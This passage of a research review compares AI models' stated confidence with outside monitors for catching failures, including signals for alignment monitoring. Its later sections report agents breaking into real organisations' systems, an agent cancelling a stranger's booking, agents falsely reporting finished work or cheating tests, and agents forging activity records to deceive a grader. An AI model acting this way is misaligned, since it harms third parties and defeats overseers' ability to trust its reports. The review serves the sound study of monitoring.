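| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
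| Optional check by a different calculation | 23 of 29 (79%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |

An optional check happens only if the agent decides it needs one, so it depends on the agent's own doubt. The agents asked for the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 attempts with a false result, and for the different calculation in 19 of 55. They got the right answer in 25 of those 26 cases. Sometimes they did their own check instead, such as repeating the calculation. When they had an optional checker but made no check of any kind, they were right in 12 of 31 attempts.

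This suggests that the checks worked but the agents went wrong in deciding whether to use them. It isn't proof, because the agents may have checked mainly when the error was obvious. The required review did not depend on the agent's confidence, so it avoided the problem of deciding when to check. It led each model to distrust one correct tool result in 31 problems, but no final answers changed.

The perfect scores probably overstate how well a required review would work elsewhere. The sample is tiny, and the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. The fault was also temporary, and in 11 of the 55 attempts with a required review, the agent got the correct result by repeating the same request.

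The faults in Yang and colleagues' experiments were persistent. Their altered code tool changed every number it printed, so running the same program again would have seemed to confirm the wrong result. An agent could still have exposed this common-mode fault by using the tool to compute a sum with a known answer, such as 2 + 2.

### Doubt that gets lost between steps

An agent's doubt can also disappear between steps. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this happens because each step passes on its decision without the uncertainty behind it. A tool call contains a tool's name and some inputs, so it looks the same whether the model had no doubt or nearly chose a different tool. The next step receives a valid instruction and treats it as reliable, which they call confidence laundering.

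Suppose an agent looks up a customer's balance and finds two customers with the same name. It picks one with 60% confidence and passes that customer's number to the next step, which reads the account balance and reports 95% confidence that it read the balance correctly. A monitor that checks only the second score would accept the answer, but the chance that both steps were right is about 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%.

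Shi and colleagues propose passing some of the model's internal activations to the next step along with each decision, because these may show what the model was unsure about as well as how unsure it was. A single confidence score isn't enough to decide whether to search again or ask the user what they meant. In a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they sampled several answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. They could predict this measure better from the activations than from the answer, a single score or a written description of the uncertainty.

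That experiment gives the proposal only modest support, because it predicted whether the model was uncertain rather than whether it was wrong. Users of many commercial models also cannot see the activations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that simpler options can help, such as attaching a score to each result or having the next step estimate the risk afresh. A developer could also use a second model to score each action.

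The weakness is real, but the argument applies only when the sub-agent had doubts to begin with. A sub-agent that believes a convincing forgery has no uncertainty to pass on. The Qwen agents that adopted wrong calculations are a better example of laundering, because their reasoning usually mentioned the conflict but the user received a number with no mention of it.

### Why stated confidence runs high

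Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers turn a language model into an assistant. After a model learns to predict text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it raised the calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, added another 2.7 points to the error. For the smaller Qwen3 model, post-training and the chat format together raised the error from 0.04 to 0.24.

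The researchers then showed each model a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own or as the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence rating. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

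The apparent source mattered in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments too. Six agents adopted a wrong calculation 40% of the time when it came from a tool, but only 2% of the time when the same wrong number came in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent could use tools, so the source may not explain the whole gap. With false search results, the adoption rates hardly differed between the two conditions.

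Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that inflate stated confidence. They used two models with 3 billion parameters and proceeded in four steps:

1. They asked a factual question and then had the model rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99.
2. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, left everything else unchanged and asked for the rating again.
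3. They selected cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings. In these cases the model favoured high ratings more for its own mistake than for the truth.
4. They compared the network's internal activity in the two versions to find the components that pushed the rating up.

The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Adjusting the activity of ten components also improved calibration. At the best setting on one set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

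Neither study used corrupted inputs, and better calibration does not necessarily make errors easier to find. Inflated confidence scores are fairly harmless if they keep their order, because the operator can raise the threshold. Inflation becomes a serious problem when the scores cluster at the top of the scale, because a threshold can then separate few of them. This happened in OMD-Bench when models reasoned step by step.

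### Prompts and signals that responded to false content

Confidence and behaviour did respond to false content in some experiments. Yang and colleagues gave six agents one of three extra instructions, and each instruction lowered adoption of the false content.

| Extra instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
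| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge helped most overall, but it also made agents reject some true information, which lowered their accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Verification left this accuracy unchanged, so it is the safer choice, although agents still adopted 70% of the false search results. Labels that marked search results as unreliable had a similar effect, with adoption at 70.3%. Further training achieved less. The best method Yang and colleagues tried lowered adoption by 1 to 5 percentage points.

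Disagreement within an ensemble was a more promising signal. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained several adapters (small sets of extra weights) on one language model. Each adapter gives its own probability for every answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability across the adapters is higher than the highest probability of any other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible.

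Suppose four adapters give answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.2, while a fifth gives A 0.3 and B 0.6. An ordinary ensemble averages these to 0.62 for A and 0.28 for B, so it answers A without showing the disagreement. Under the stricter rule, the system returns both answers because the lowest probability for A (0.3) is below the highest for B (0.6).

Across three models, the system committed to a single answer on 87% to 92% of questions when the accompanying text was clean, and on 65% to 71% when it was corrupted. Treating a refusal to commit as an alarm would therefore flag 29% to 35% of the questions with corrupted text, and falsely flag 8% to 13% of those with clean text. On one of the models, Gemma, the probability bounds detected corrupted text better than every other method compared.

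This is evidence that a model's own uncertainty can react to corrupted text. The rule needed no threshold, but it missed about two thirds of the corrupted cases. The result is consistent with the theoretical limit on ensembles, which rules out detection only when corrupted inputs are indistinguishable from clean ones. Manchingal and colleagues also compared their system with semantic entropy, which samples several answers from a model, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Their system was more accurate at a fixed coverage on open-ended questions with accompanying text.

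The models' internal activations gave the clearest separation between correct and altered tool results. Yang and colleagues recorded the activations of three open models just after a code tool had returned its first result, and trained a simple classifier to tell correct results from altered ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.993 for all three models, even though they often adopted the altered results. A confidence score that used this information could have flagged altered results very well.

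Such a classifier may not work for other faults. The researchers trained it on labelled examples of the same kind of error, which an operator seldom has in advance. Half of those errors reversed the sign of the result. The correct result of a calculation also follows from the question, so a capable model has something to compare the tool's number with. When a search returns an ordinary-looking but false claim and the model never learned the true fact, the model may have nothing to compare the claim with, and so no conflict for its activations to reflect.

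## Direct comparisons of confidence with outside monitors

The value of an outside monitor depends on which failures it catches that the model's own confidence misses. To measure this, a study must score both on the same failures. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) did so for video of robotic surgery. Its monitor was far better at flagging failures than a standard confidence score for one network and worse for another.

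### A monitor for surgical video

A segmentation network labels each pixel of a video frame, here as surgical instrument or background. The pixels labeled as instrument form a mask, which other software can use to track the tools. Pham and colleagues judge a mask by its intersection over union, the area it shares with the correct mask divided by the total area the two masks cover. If each mask covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the ratio is 80/120, or 0.67. They define failure as a ratio below 0.75 or, less strictly, below 0.5.

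The monitor leaves the segmentation network unchanged and computes 22 numbers, or features, for each frame:

- Seven measure confidence, such as the average entropy of the pixels.
- Six describe the mask's shape, such as the number of separate pieces and the length of the outline.
- Five measure change over time, such as the overlap with the previous frame's mask.
- Four measure image quality: brightness, sharpness, contrast and glare.

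Computing these numbers takes about half a millisecond per frame. A classifier made of many small decision trees then turns them into a risk score. The classifier needs known correct masks only during training.

This monitor is only partly an outside one. It has no second camera, so the theoretical limit on scores computed from the input still applies, but it can use information in the video that the network's probabilities leave out.

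### An unseen type of corruption

The data came from ten recordings, seven for training and calibration and three for testing. The researchers applied six types of corruption, such as blur, noise and heavy compression, at five severities to the 825 test frames. They trained the monitor on five types and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each type in turn.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.481 for average pixel entropy, and it beat entropy on all six corruption types. Training the monitor on all six types raised its AUROC only to 0.827, so it had not simply memorized what each corruption looks like. A version trained only on clean frames reached 0.753.

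Entropy did worse than chance on several corruptions, with an AUROC of 0.319 for noise and 0.331 for changes in brightness. In those cases, the network was usually less uncertain on the frames it got wrong. This may be because a network that finds an instrument is unsure about the pixels along its edge, while one that overlooks the instrument confidently labels everything as background. Reversing the score would not be safe, because entropy worked well for changes in contrast (0.839).

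Unlike raw entropy, a trained monitor can learn such patterns from labelled failures. For a fairer comparison, Pham and colleagues also trained a monitor on the confidence features alone, and they report that the full set of features did only modestly better on unseen corruptions. Most of the gap between 0.814 and 0.481 therefore seems to come from learning how to interpret the network's confidence rather than from the other signals. In the monitor trained for clean frames, confidence features accounted for 58% of total feature importance by a standard measure, image quality for 21%, shape for 17% and change over time for 5%. The 58% includes the share of the frame that the mask covers, which measures shape rather than confidence.

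### Does the monitor detect failures or corruption?

As in Heng and Soh's tests, a monitor could do well on a mixture of clean and corrupted frames just by recognizing corruption. Pham and colleagues therefore ran a control on only corrupted frames, measuring how well the monitor and entropy each separated correct masks from failed ones. The AUROC was 0.946 for the monitor and 0.594 for entropy.

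This rules out the simplest shortcut, but the monitor could still score higher by recognizing how severe the corruption is. Suppose a network fails on 10% of lightly corrupted frames and 90% of heavily corrupted ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. A score that measured only severity would have an AUROC of 0.90, although it could not tell a correct mask from a failed one within either severity level.

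The results within each severity are therefore more informative. The monitor's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, while entropy's was between 0.37 and 0.51, so the monitor does detect failures. Some of its advantage could still come from recognizing which type of corruption does the most harm, since each severity combines all six types.

### False alarms and a small test set

At the single threshold used in this control, the monitor raised false alarms on 8% of correct frames at the lowest severity and 40.4% at the middle one. Suppose 70 of 1,000 frames fail and the monitor catches 63 of them. With a false alarm rate of 40%, the 930 correct frames would set off 372 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would flag an actual failure. Pham and colleagues conclude that the alarm is not ready for clinical use.

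The researchers also set the threshold to miss 10% of failures overall. At that threshold, the monitor missed 50.5% of failures at the lowest corruption severity and 5.2% at the highest. Using a separate threshold for each severity brought every miss rate to about 10%, but it raised the false alarm rate on corrupted frames from 17.6% to 34.2% overall, and from 12.8% to 58.7% at the lowest severity. The researchers knew the severity because they had created the corruption, but a hospital would have to estimate it.

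The test frames came from only three recordings, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so the researchers resampled whole recordings instead of individual frames. On clean video, this gave a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.99 for the monitor's AUROC and 0.07 to 0.90 for entropy's. These intervals are too wide to show which is better on clean video. The 24,750 corrupted frames are copies of frames from the same three recordings, so they provide little evidence of how the monitor would perform on other operations.

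### The network on which confidence won

Pham and colleagues then applied the same monitor, without retraining, to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. Entropy now did better than the monitor, with an AUROC of 0.984 against 0.896 under the looser definition of failure and 0.988 against 0.930 under the stricter one.

The two networks failed differently. The original network was trained on this kind of surgery and failed on 6.9% of clean frames, often with a plausible but incomplete mask. SAM2 had no such training and failed on 51.2% of clean frames, and its pixel probabilities were uncertain when it failed. It also received a box around each instrument, taken from the correct masks, so it was very unlikely to miss an instrument and confidently label everything as background.

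The monitor had learned patterns specific to the first network, including how its confidence behaved when it failed. A monitor trained on SAM2's own failures reached 0.997, but entropy alone was already so good that the monitor could add little. An operator therefore needs labelled failures from the model in use to know whether its confidence is enough on its own.

### Comparing a detector with a second vision model

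An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box and so no score to check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor for this problem that compares the internal features of the YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabeled images.

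The monitor converts both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. The researchers trained it on about 58,000 photographs so that the angle would be small when the detector found every person and large when it missed anyone. They chose an angle because two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so meaningless features should produce a warning by default.

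Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a test set of ordinary photographs. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many photographs the monitor rejected in total, so the loss of coverage is unclear.

The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar images. With the same threshold, the share of people the detector found rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, and from 29.1% to 34.2% on average over weather, cartoons, sketches and other unusual styles. The detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the images that passed the monitor, so the default warning evidently did not work well on these images.

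The study did not compare the monitor with the detector's own confidence. The researchers discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.5, so a simple baseline could have treated several boxes just below that limit as a warning. The study's baselines were four detectors of unfamiliar inputs and a classifier that used only DINO's features. On ordinary photographs, the three unfamiliar-input detectors that used YOLOv8's features were close to chance at predicting missed people, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54, against 0.93 for the monitor. These three had no labelled failures to learn from, and a photograph in which the object detector misses someone need not be unusual.

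The DINO classifier did have those labels, and with it the detector found 69.1% of the people in accepted photographs. An ordinary classifier that used both models' features raised this to 83.7%, almost as much as the angle did. Combining the two sets of features therefore matters more than how the monitor compares them. But both models receive the same photograph, so neither would detect an old frame from a frozen camera.

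### A gas sensor that reconstructs its own signal

Zhou, Minami and Yoshikawa (2026), in *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals*, use a method closer to the engineers' residual. Their device has twelve sensor channels, each coated with a different polymer film that absorbs gas, swells and produces an electrical signal. A neural network takes all twelve signals as input and estimates how much water vapour and ethanol is in the air and how much of each the films have absorbed. It also reconstructs the signals it received.

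The monitor compares each measured signal with a network's reconstruction of it. The network learned from healthy recordings, in which the twelve channels vary together in characteristic ways. If one channel shifts by itself, its reconstruction tends to stay close to the value expected from the other eleven, so the difference is large in the faulty channel. This is analytic redundancy, except that the relation between channels is learned instead of known in advance. When the researchers added a false offset to one channel or weakened its signal, the difference grew and showed which channel was wrong.

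The estimated gas concentrations changed only modestly under these faults, so a large mismatch suggests a faulty sensor but not necessarily a wrong estimate.

A second check uses the physics of absorption. If C is the amount of gas in a film and G the amount in the air, then

dC/dt = (K·G − C)/τ

where K describes how strongly the film absorbs the gas and τ how quickly. The residual is the left side minus the right side, calculated from the network's own estimates. When the researchers cut five seconds out of a recording and joined the ends, each value still looked normal and the reconstruction matched. But the amount of gas in the film seemed to change faster than the equation allows, and the residual spiked at the join. The same happened when they replaced 20 seconds with a stretch of another genuine recording.

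Zhou and colleagues report that this check detected 48 of 50 cuts and all 50 replacements. They looked only around the known joins and counted a detection if the residual in any of the twelve channels exceeded the 99th percentile of the rest of the recording. An undamaged stretch could sometimes be counted as a detection too, so the size of the peaks is better evidence. In the best channel, the typical peak was 3.4 times the 99th percentile for cuts and 8.6 times for replacements.

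Neither check can detect a replay of an entire healthy recording, because the replay obeys the equations and all the channels agree. They also can't detect that someone diluted the gas before it reached the sensor. The study didn't compare these residuals with a confidence score, so it shows that they detect faults but not that they do so better than confidence would.

### Moving the camera to identify a fault

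A robot can also act to make a fault easier to diagnose. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) simulates a spacecraft navigating around an asteroid by camera. If the software finds few landmarks in an image, the lens may be damaged or the camera may be pointing at a dark region.

Their method runs six tests on the images, such as counting the landmarks and measuring how far they move between frames. It compares the results with what a simulation predicts for a healthy camera and for each of three problems: a damaged sensor, a scene that moves too fast and a view with too little detail. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each problem. Suppose the only possibilities are a damaged sensor and a view with too little detail, and they start out equally likely. If the results are three times as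 likely with a damaged sensor, the probability of damage rises to 75%. If the spacecraft then turns and the new results are nine times as likely with damage, the odds of damage become 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

The software chooses the turn by searching for movements whose predicted results differ most between the possible faults, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. Secret test signals do not reveal the worst-case attacks on linear systems that Pasqualetti and colleagues studied. The faults here are accidental, and their effect on the image depends on where the camera points, so a movement can reveal something new.

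Han and colleagues compared their method, which chooses its movements deliberately, with fixed thresholds on the tests, with the same method without deliberate movements, and with random movements. They did not compare it with a confidence score. Every method diagnosed severe faults correctly within 0.4 seconds, but only the one that chose its movements diagnosed mild faults correctly in all three scenarios. The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is one of three listed faults, so these results don't show how it would handle an unexpected problem.

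### Scoring an agent's actions with a second model

For language model agents, researchers have compared outside signals directly with stated confidence. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) gave a second language model the same text the agent had read and the action it proposed, such as a tool call or a program. They asked the second model whether the action was correct and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the signal. Another version used the probability the second model assigned to the values in the agent's tool call.

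The table compares the "yes" probability with the agent's stated confidence. The numbers are AUROCs for agents from one family of commercial models.

| Task | Second model | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 0.825 | 0.598 |
| Long tasks in simulated apps | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| Database queries | 0.733 | 0.715 |
| Tool calls that lack a required value | 0.517 | 0.528 |
| Tool calls that may use the wrong function | 0.592 | 0.624 |

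The advantage on programming problems is large, but it was measured on only 139 solutions and with a large second model. Across five other datasets, with 2,439 cases in total, the average advantage was just 0.022. The two signals were about equally good on a common test of tool calls with agents from two other model families.

Part of the advantage may come from measuring confidence with output probabilities instead of a stated number. When Zhao and colleagues had the same Qwen model judge the same actions both ways, its "yes" probability beat its stated number by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. The agent's own output probabilities might therefore have done as well as a second model's, but the study did not test this because providers of commercial models often hide those probabilities.

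The likelihood scores can also be reversed, much like the entropy in the surgical videos. If the correct call needs an unusual value, the second model may rate a common but wrong value as more likely. On some tasks, actions with a higher likelihood were therefore wrong more often. The researchers used labelled examples to decide which way to read the score on each task, and they warn against applying that choice to other tasks.

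These tests did not corrupt what the agent read. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the text alone, so the claims don't cover cases where the agent correctly copied a plausible but false tool result. For other errors, how much the second model adds depends on whether the two models tend to make different mistakes.

### Running the agent again

A user can also run an agent several times and see whether the answers agree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents built on four models, running each agent ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. For three of the models, it compared agreement over five runs with the models' stated confidence on the same 100 questions.

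| Model | Agreement between runs | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 |

Agreement had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all three models, but was still a weak signal. The best consistency measure for each model scored between 0.62 and 0.78 on the full set of questions. These figures are slightly inflated because Mehta chose the best measure using the same questions.

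Consistency across runs fails as a signal when an agent makes the same mistake every time. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs and its most common answer was wrong. For three models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from between 74% and 82% to 87% or 88%, while covering 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%.

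Agreement is also of little use if the agent hardly varies. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, two commercial agents produced the same tool call in about 95% of repeated attempts. For these agents, agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the second model's likelihood scores. For more variable agents, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, about as good as the second model.

Repeated runs share the same input, so they are not independent evidence about the world. Mehta's agents all searched one fixed set of documents. If that set contained a false document, some runs might find it while others did not, and their answers might then disagree. But if every run found it and it was convincing, the runs would probably agree on the wrong answer. Mehta did not add false documents, so his results concern errors that agents make with sound inputs.

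### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of confidence with an outside signal on corrupted inputs would have these steps:

1. Define a failure as a wrong output, and score both signals on the same outputs.
2. If the outside monitor learns from labelled failures, train a second monitor on the same labels using only confidence scores.
3. Leave at least one type of corruption out of training and test on it.
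4. Measure how well each signal separates failures from correct answers within one type and severity of corruption.
5. Fix the alarm threshold before the test. Then report false alarms and missed failures at that threshold, for clean inputs and for each severity.
6. Calculate the uncertainty from independent units, such as operations or cameras, and not from individual frames.

The studies above meet these conditions to different degrees.

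| Study | Corruption absent from training | Confidence baseline | False alarms at a set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including a trained one | Yes, by severity |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Yes, weather and artistic styles | None | Fixed at 5% on ordinary photographs only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | None | No |
| Han and colleagues | No | None | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | No corrupted inputs | Stated confidence | No |
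| Mehta | No corrupted inputs | Stated confidence | No |

The direct evidence on corrupted inputs therefore comes mainly from one study with three test recordings, in which a trained confidence monitor did nearly as well as the full monitor.

### Difficulty, chance and cost

A signal can look useful just because it tracks how hard a question is. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether semantic entropy could show when to pass a question from a small language model to a larger one. They computed it from ten of the small model's answers, and it is higher the more those answers differ in meaning. On artificial arithmetic problems, it detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830, which they at first accepted as a success. They then found that a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question reached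 0.839 without running any model.

On a set of school mathematics problems, disagreement between answers had a similar AUROC, 0.871, but the number of steps in the reference solution, a measure of difficulty, reached only 0.649. On a second sample of problems, the AUROCs were 0.863 and 0.621. Here disagreement did carry information beyond difficulty, but its AUROC alone would not have distinguished this result from the earlier one.

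Difficulty may explain part of Mehta's results too. After he controlled for question difficulty, consistency was still related to accuracy for three of his models, but not for Claude. For corrupted images, the equivalent check is whether a monitor predicts failures better than a simple measure of how blurred or noisy the image is.

Results from small samples can also be misleading. In an early test on 15 questions, Pishehvar and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63 for predicting when the larger model would correct an error. With 100 questions, the AUROCs fell to 0.50 to 0.53.

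If an agent can see its score and react to it, the test also needs a control group that sees random numbers. Zhao and colleagues showed an agent the second model's score after each step. On tasks that required shell commands, the agent's success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, compared with 44.0% when it saw random numbers. On tasks in simulated apps, it rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%. Without this control, the second result would have looked like a success for the monitor. The researchers say the results differed because failed steps in the apps usually produced an error message, so the agent already knew about them, whereas about half of the wrong shell commands gave no sign of an error.

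Even when a signal works, using it can take more compute than sending every question to a larger model. In Pishehvar and colleagues' test on school mathematics, the larger model used roughly 12 times as much compute per answer as the small one, judging by their sizes. Counting one small-model answer as one unit, sampling ten small answers and passing 56% of the questions on to the larger model took 10 + 0.56 × 12 ≈ 16.7 units per question, while sending every question straight to the larger model took 12. With five samples instead of ten, the signal was about as accurate, and the total fell to between 9.8 and 11.6 units.

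## What independent signals exist for monitoring the alignment of AI systems

Alignment monitoring means watching an AI system in use for actions that its developers or users would not want. The system is often an agent that can change files, spend money or contact people, so its failures can be unwanted actions as well as wrong answers. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists the oversight of agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track at AI companies.

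### False context and wrong aims

An agent can do something unwanted because its context is false. It may have read a forged document or been misinformed about where it is working, and its action would have been fine if the context had been true. An agent can also have a true context but wrong aims, and so pursue something nobody asked for or use means nobody would approve of.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment. It defines a mistake as harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it didn't know needed maintenance. It defines misalignment as harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as when a system gives confident answers that it knows are wrong and can defend them under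 close scrutiny.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a recent set of security tests in which Claude agents were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the test machines online, and the agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. The paper also describes an Australian man who asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. Nothing in the account suggests that this agent had false information.

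False context and wrong aims can also occur together. In the security tests, false instructions led both an older and a newer Claude model to begin an attack. The newer model stopped when it concluded that its target was probably real, but the older one continued after reaching the same conclusion. The false instructions don't explain why it continued.

### Why confidence does not settle either question

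A confidence score estimates whether an answer is right or an action will succeed, assuming that what the model has read is true. As the theory of plausible false content shows, no score computed from the context alone can detect a falsehood that fits the rest of the context as well as the truth would.

A model's confidence that an action will succeed doesn't measure whether anyone wants the action. The gym agent could have been correctly 99% confident that cancelling the reservation would move its user up one place, so even a perfectly calibrated estimate of success would have given it no reason to stop.

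A developer could instead ask the agent how likely its user is to approve of the action. This might help with a well-meaning agent, and the newer Claude model's decision to stop suggests that such judgement can work. But if the agent's aims are wrong, they can also influence its answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

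Their tests of 15 models also show that calibration can improve without making failures easier to find. The newer models were generally better calibrated, but on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, their confidence separated successes from failures little better than that of older models, and for some of the newest models the separation was worse.

### Five candidate signals

The table lists signals that could supplement the agent's own confidence. They differ in how much they depend on the agent.

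| Signal | What the monitor compares | Failures it can share with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment records | The agent's report and the actual state of files, accounts or databases | Records that the agent can alter, or that come through the same faulty tool |
| Fixed rules | A proposed action and a list of what is permitted | False readings that the rules use as inputs |
| Internal activations | The agent's internal activity and patterns linked to known misbehaviour | The same false context and the same gaps in knowledge |
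| Written reasoning | The agent's reasoning, its action and its instructions | Nearly all of them, because the same model writes the reasoning |
| A different model | The proposed action and a judgement based on other evidence | Similar training, and any source that both models use |

### Records of what the agent did

Agents' reports about their own work are sometimes false. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, cites developers' tests with impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Running the program on new test cases could expose such a false report, however confident it sounded.

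In τ-bench, a test that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent deals with a simulated customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The test then checks whether the airline's database ended up in the correct state, regardless of what the agent said about it.

The comparison is reliable only if the target is correct. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong target answers, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The agents' confidence looked better calibrated on these tasks, as expected when confident correct solutions no longer count as failures.

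Checking only the final state can also miss a bad procedure. In an example from the same paper, an agent changes a booking as requested but skips the identity check because the caller mentioned a booking reference. The database ends up correct, but the same shortcut could let the agent change a booking for someone who guessed the reference.

For a robot, the record has to come from measuring the intended result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not confirm that the robot is holding the cup, and that completing the washing motions does not show that the cup is clean.

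The agent must also be unable to change the record. Lu and Bengio describe an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents had to obtain secret codes by exploiting software flaws. The agents found a way to calculate the codes instead. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would inspect their activity records, and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how to make their results look legitimate. Some developed ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

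If an agent can edit a log, the log is no more independent than the agent's own reports. Lu and Bengio propose sending copies of the agent's actions and network traffic to a separate monitor through a one-way channel. The monitor would store its findings where the agent could not write, and would report them to a person by another route. They give no test results for this design.

Even a good record helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI saw unauthorised communication and internet access among its agents in late May but did not recognise what they meant. The wider investigation began only after a security alarm on 19 July.

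### Fixed rules on permitted actions

A fixed rule blocks a forbidden action however confident the agent is. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) describes a layer of rules for a small satellite controlled by an AI model. Before the satellite carries out a command, the software checks six conditions, including that the battery is more than 20% charged and that the chance of a collision is below 1 in 10,000. The software cancels the command if the violation is serious. If it is less serious, the software substitutes a safe default and notifies the ground. The time needed for these checks depends on the number of rules, not on the size of the AI model.

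The evidence so far is a worked example in simulation, which shows how the rules operate but not how many bad commands they would catch on a real satellite. The rules also depend on their inputs. If the software has a false value for the battery charge, it will approve a command that drains the battery.

One of the six conditions uses the AI model's own uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout. Barma and colleagues argue that radiation damage to the network raises this uncertainty even when the network's answer looks confident. That may be true of random damage to the weights, but because this condition relies on the model's own uncertainty, it is far less independent of the model than the battery limit is.

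Rabanser and colleagues note that rule-based monitors can offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure. Rules can only forbid actions that someone anticipated. A rule that people may cancel only their own reservations would have stopped the gym agent, but the booking software did not enforce one. A ban on all cancellations would also have stopped it, but would have prevented the agent from cancelling its own user's classes.

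### Readings of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In the experiments with altered tool results, a probe separated correct results from false ones almost perfectly, even when the agents adopted the false ones.

Probes can also look for signs of wrong aims. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by a method its developers did not intend. The company built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. Confidence would be a poor warning sign here, because a model that has found a way to cheat on a test may be highly confident of passing it.

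A simpler method uses individual neurons, the units inside the network, without training a classifier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and how they affect the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

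Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in a model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. The difference between the two versions resembles a residual. It can show that something changed, but it would not reveal wrong aims that the original model already had.

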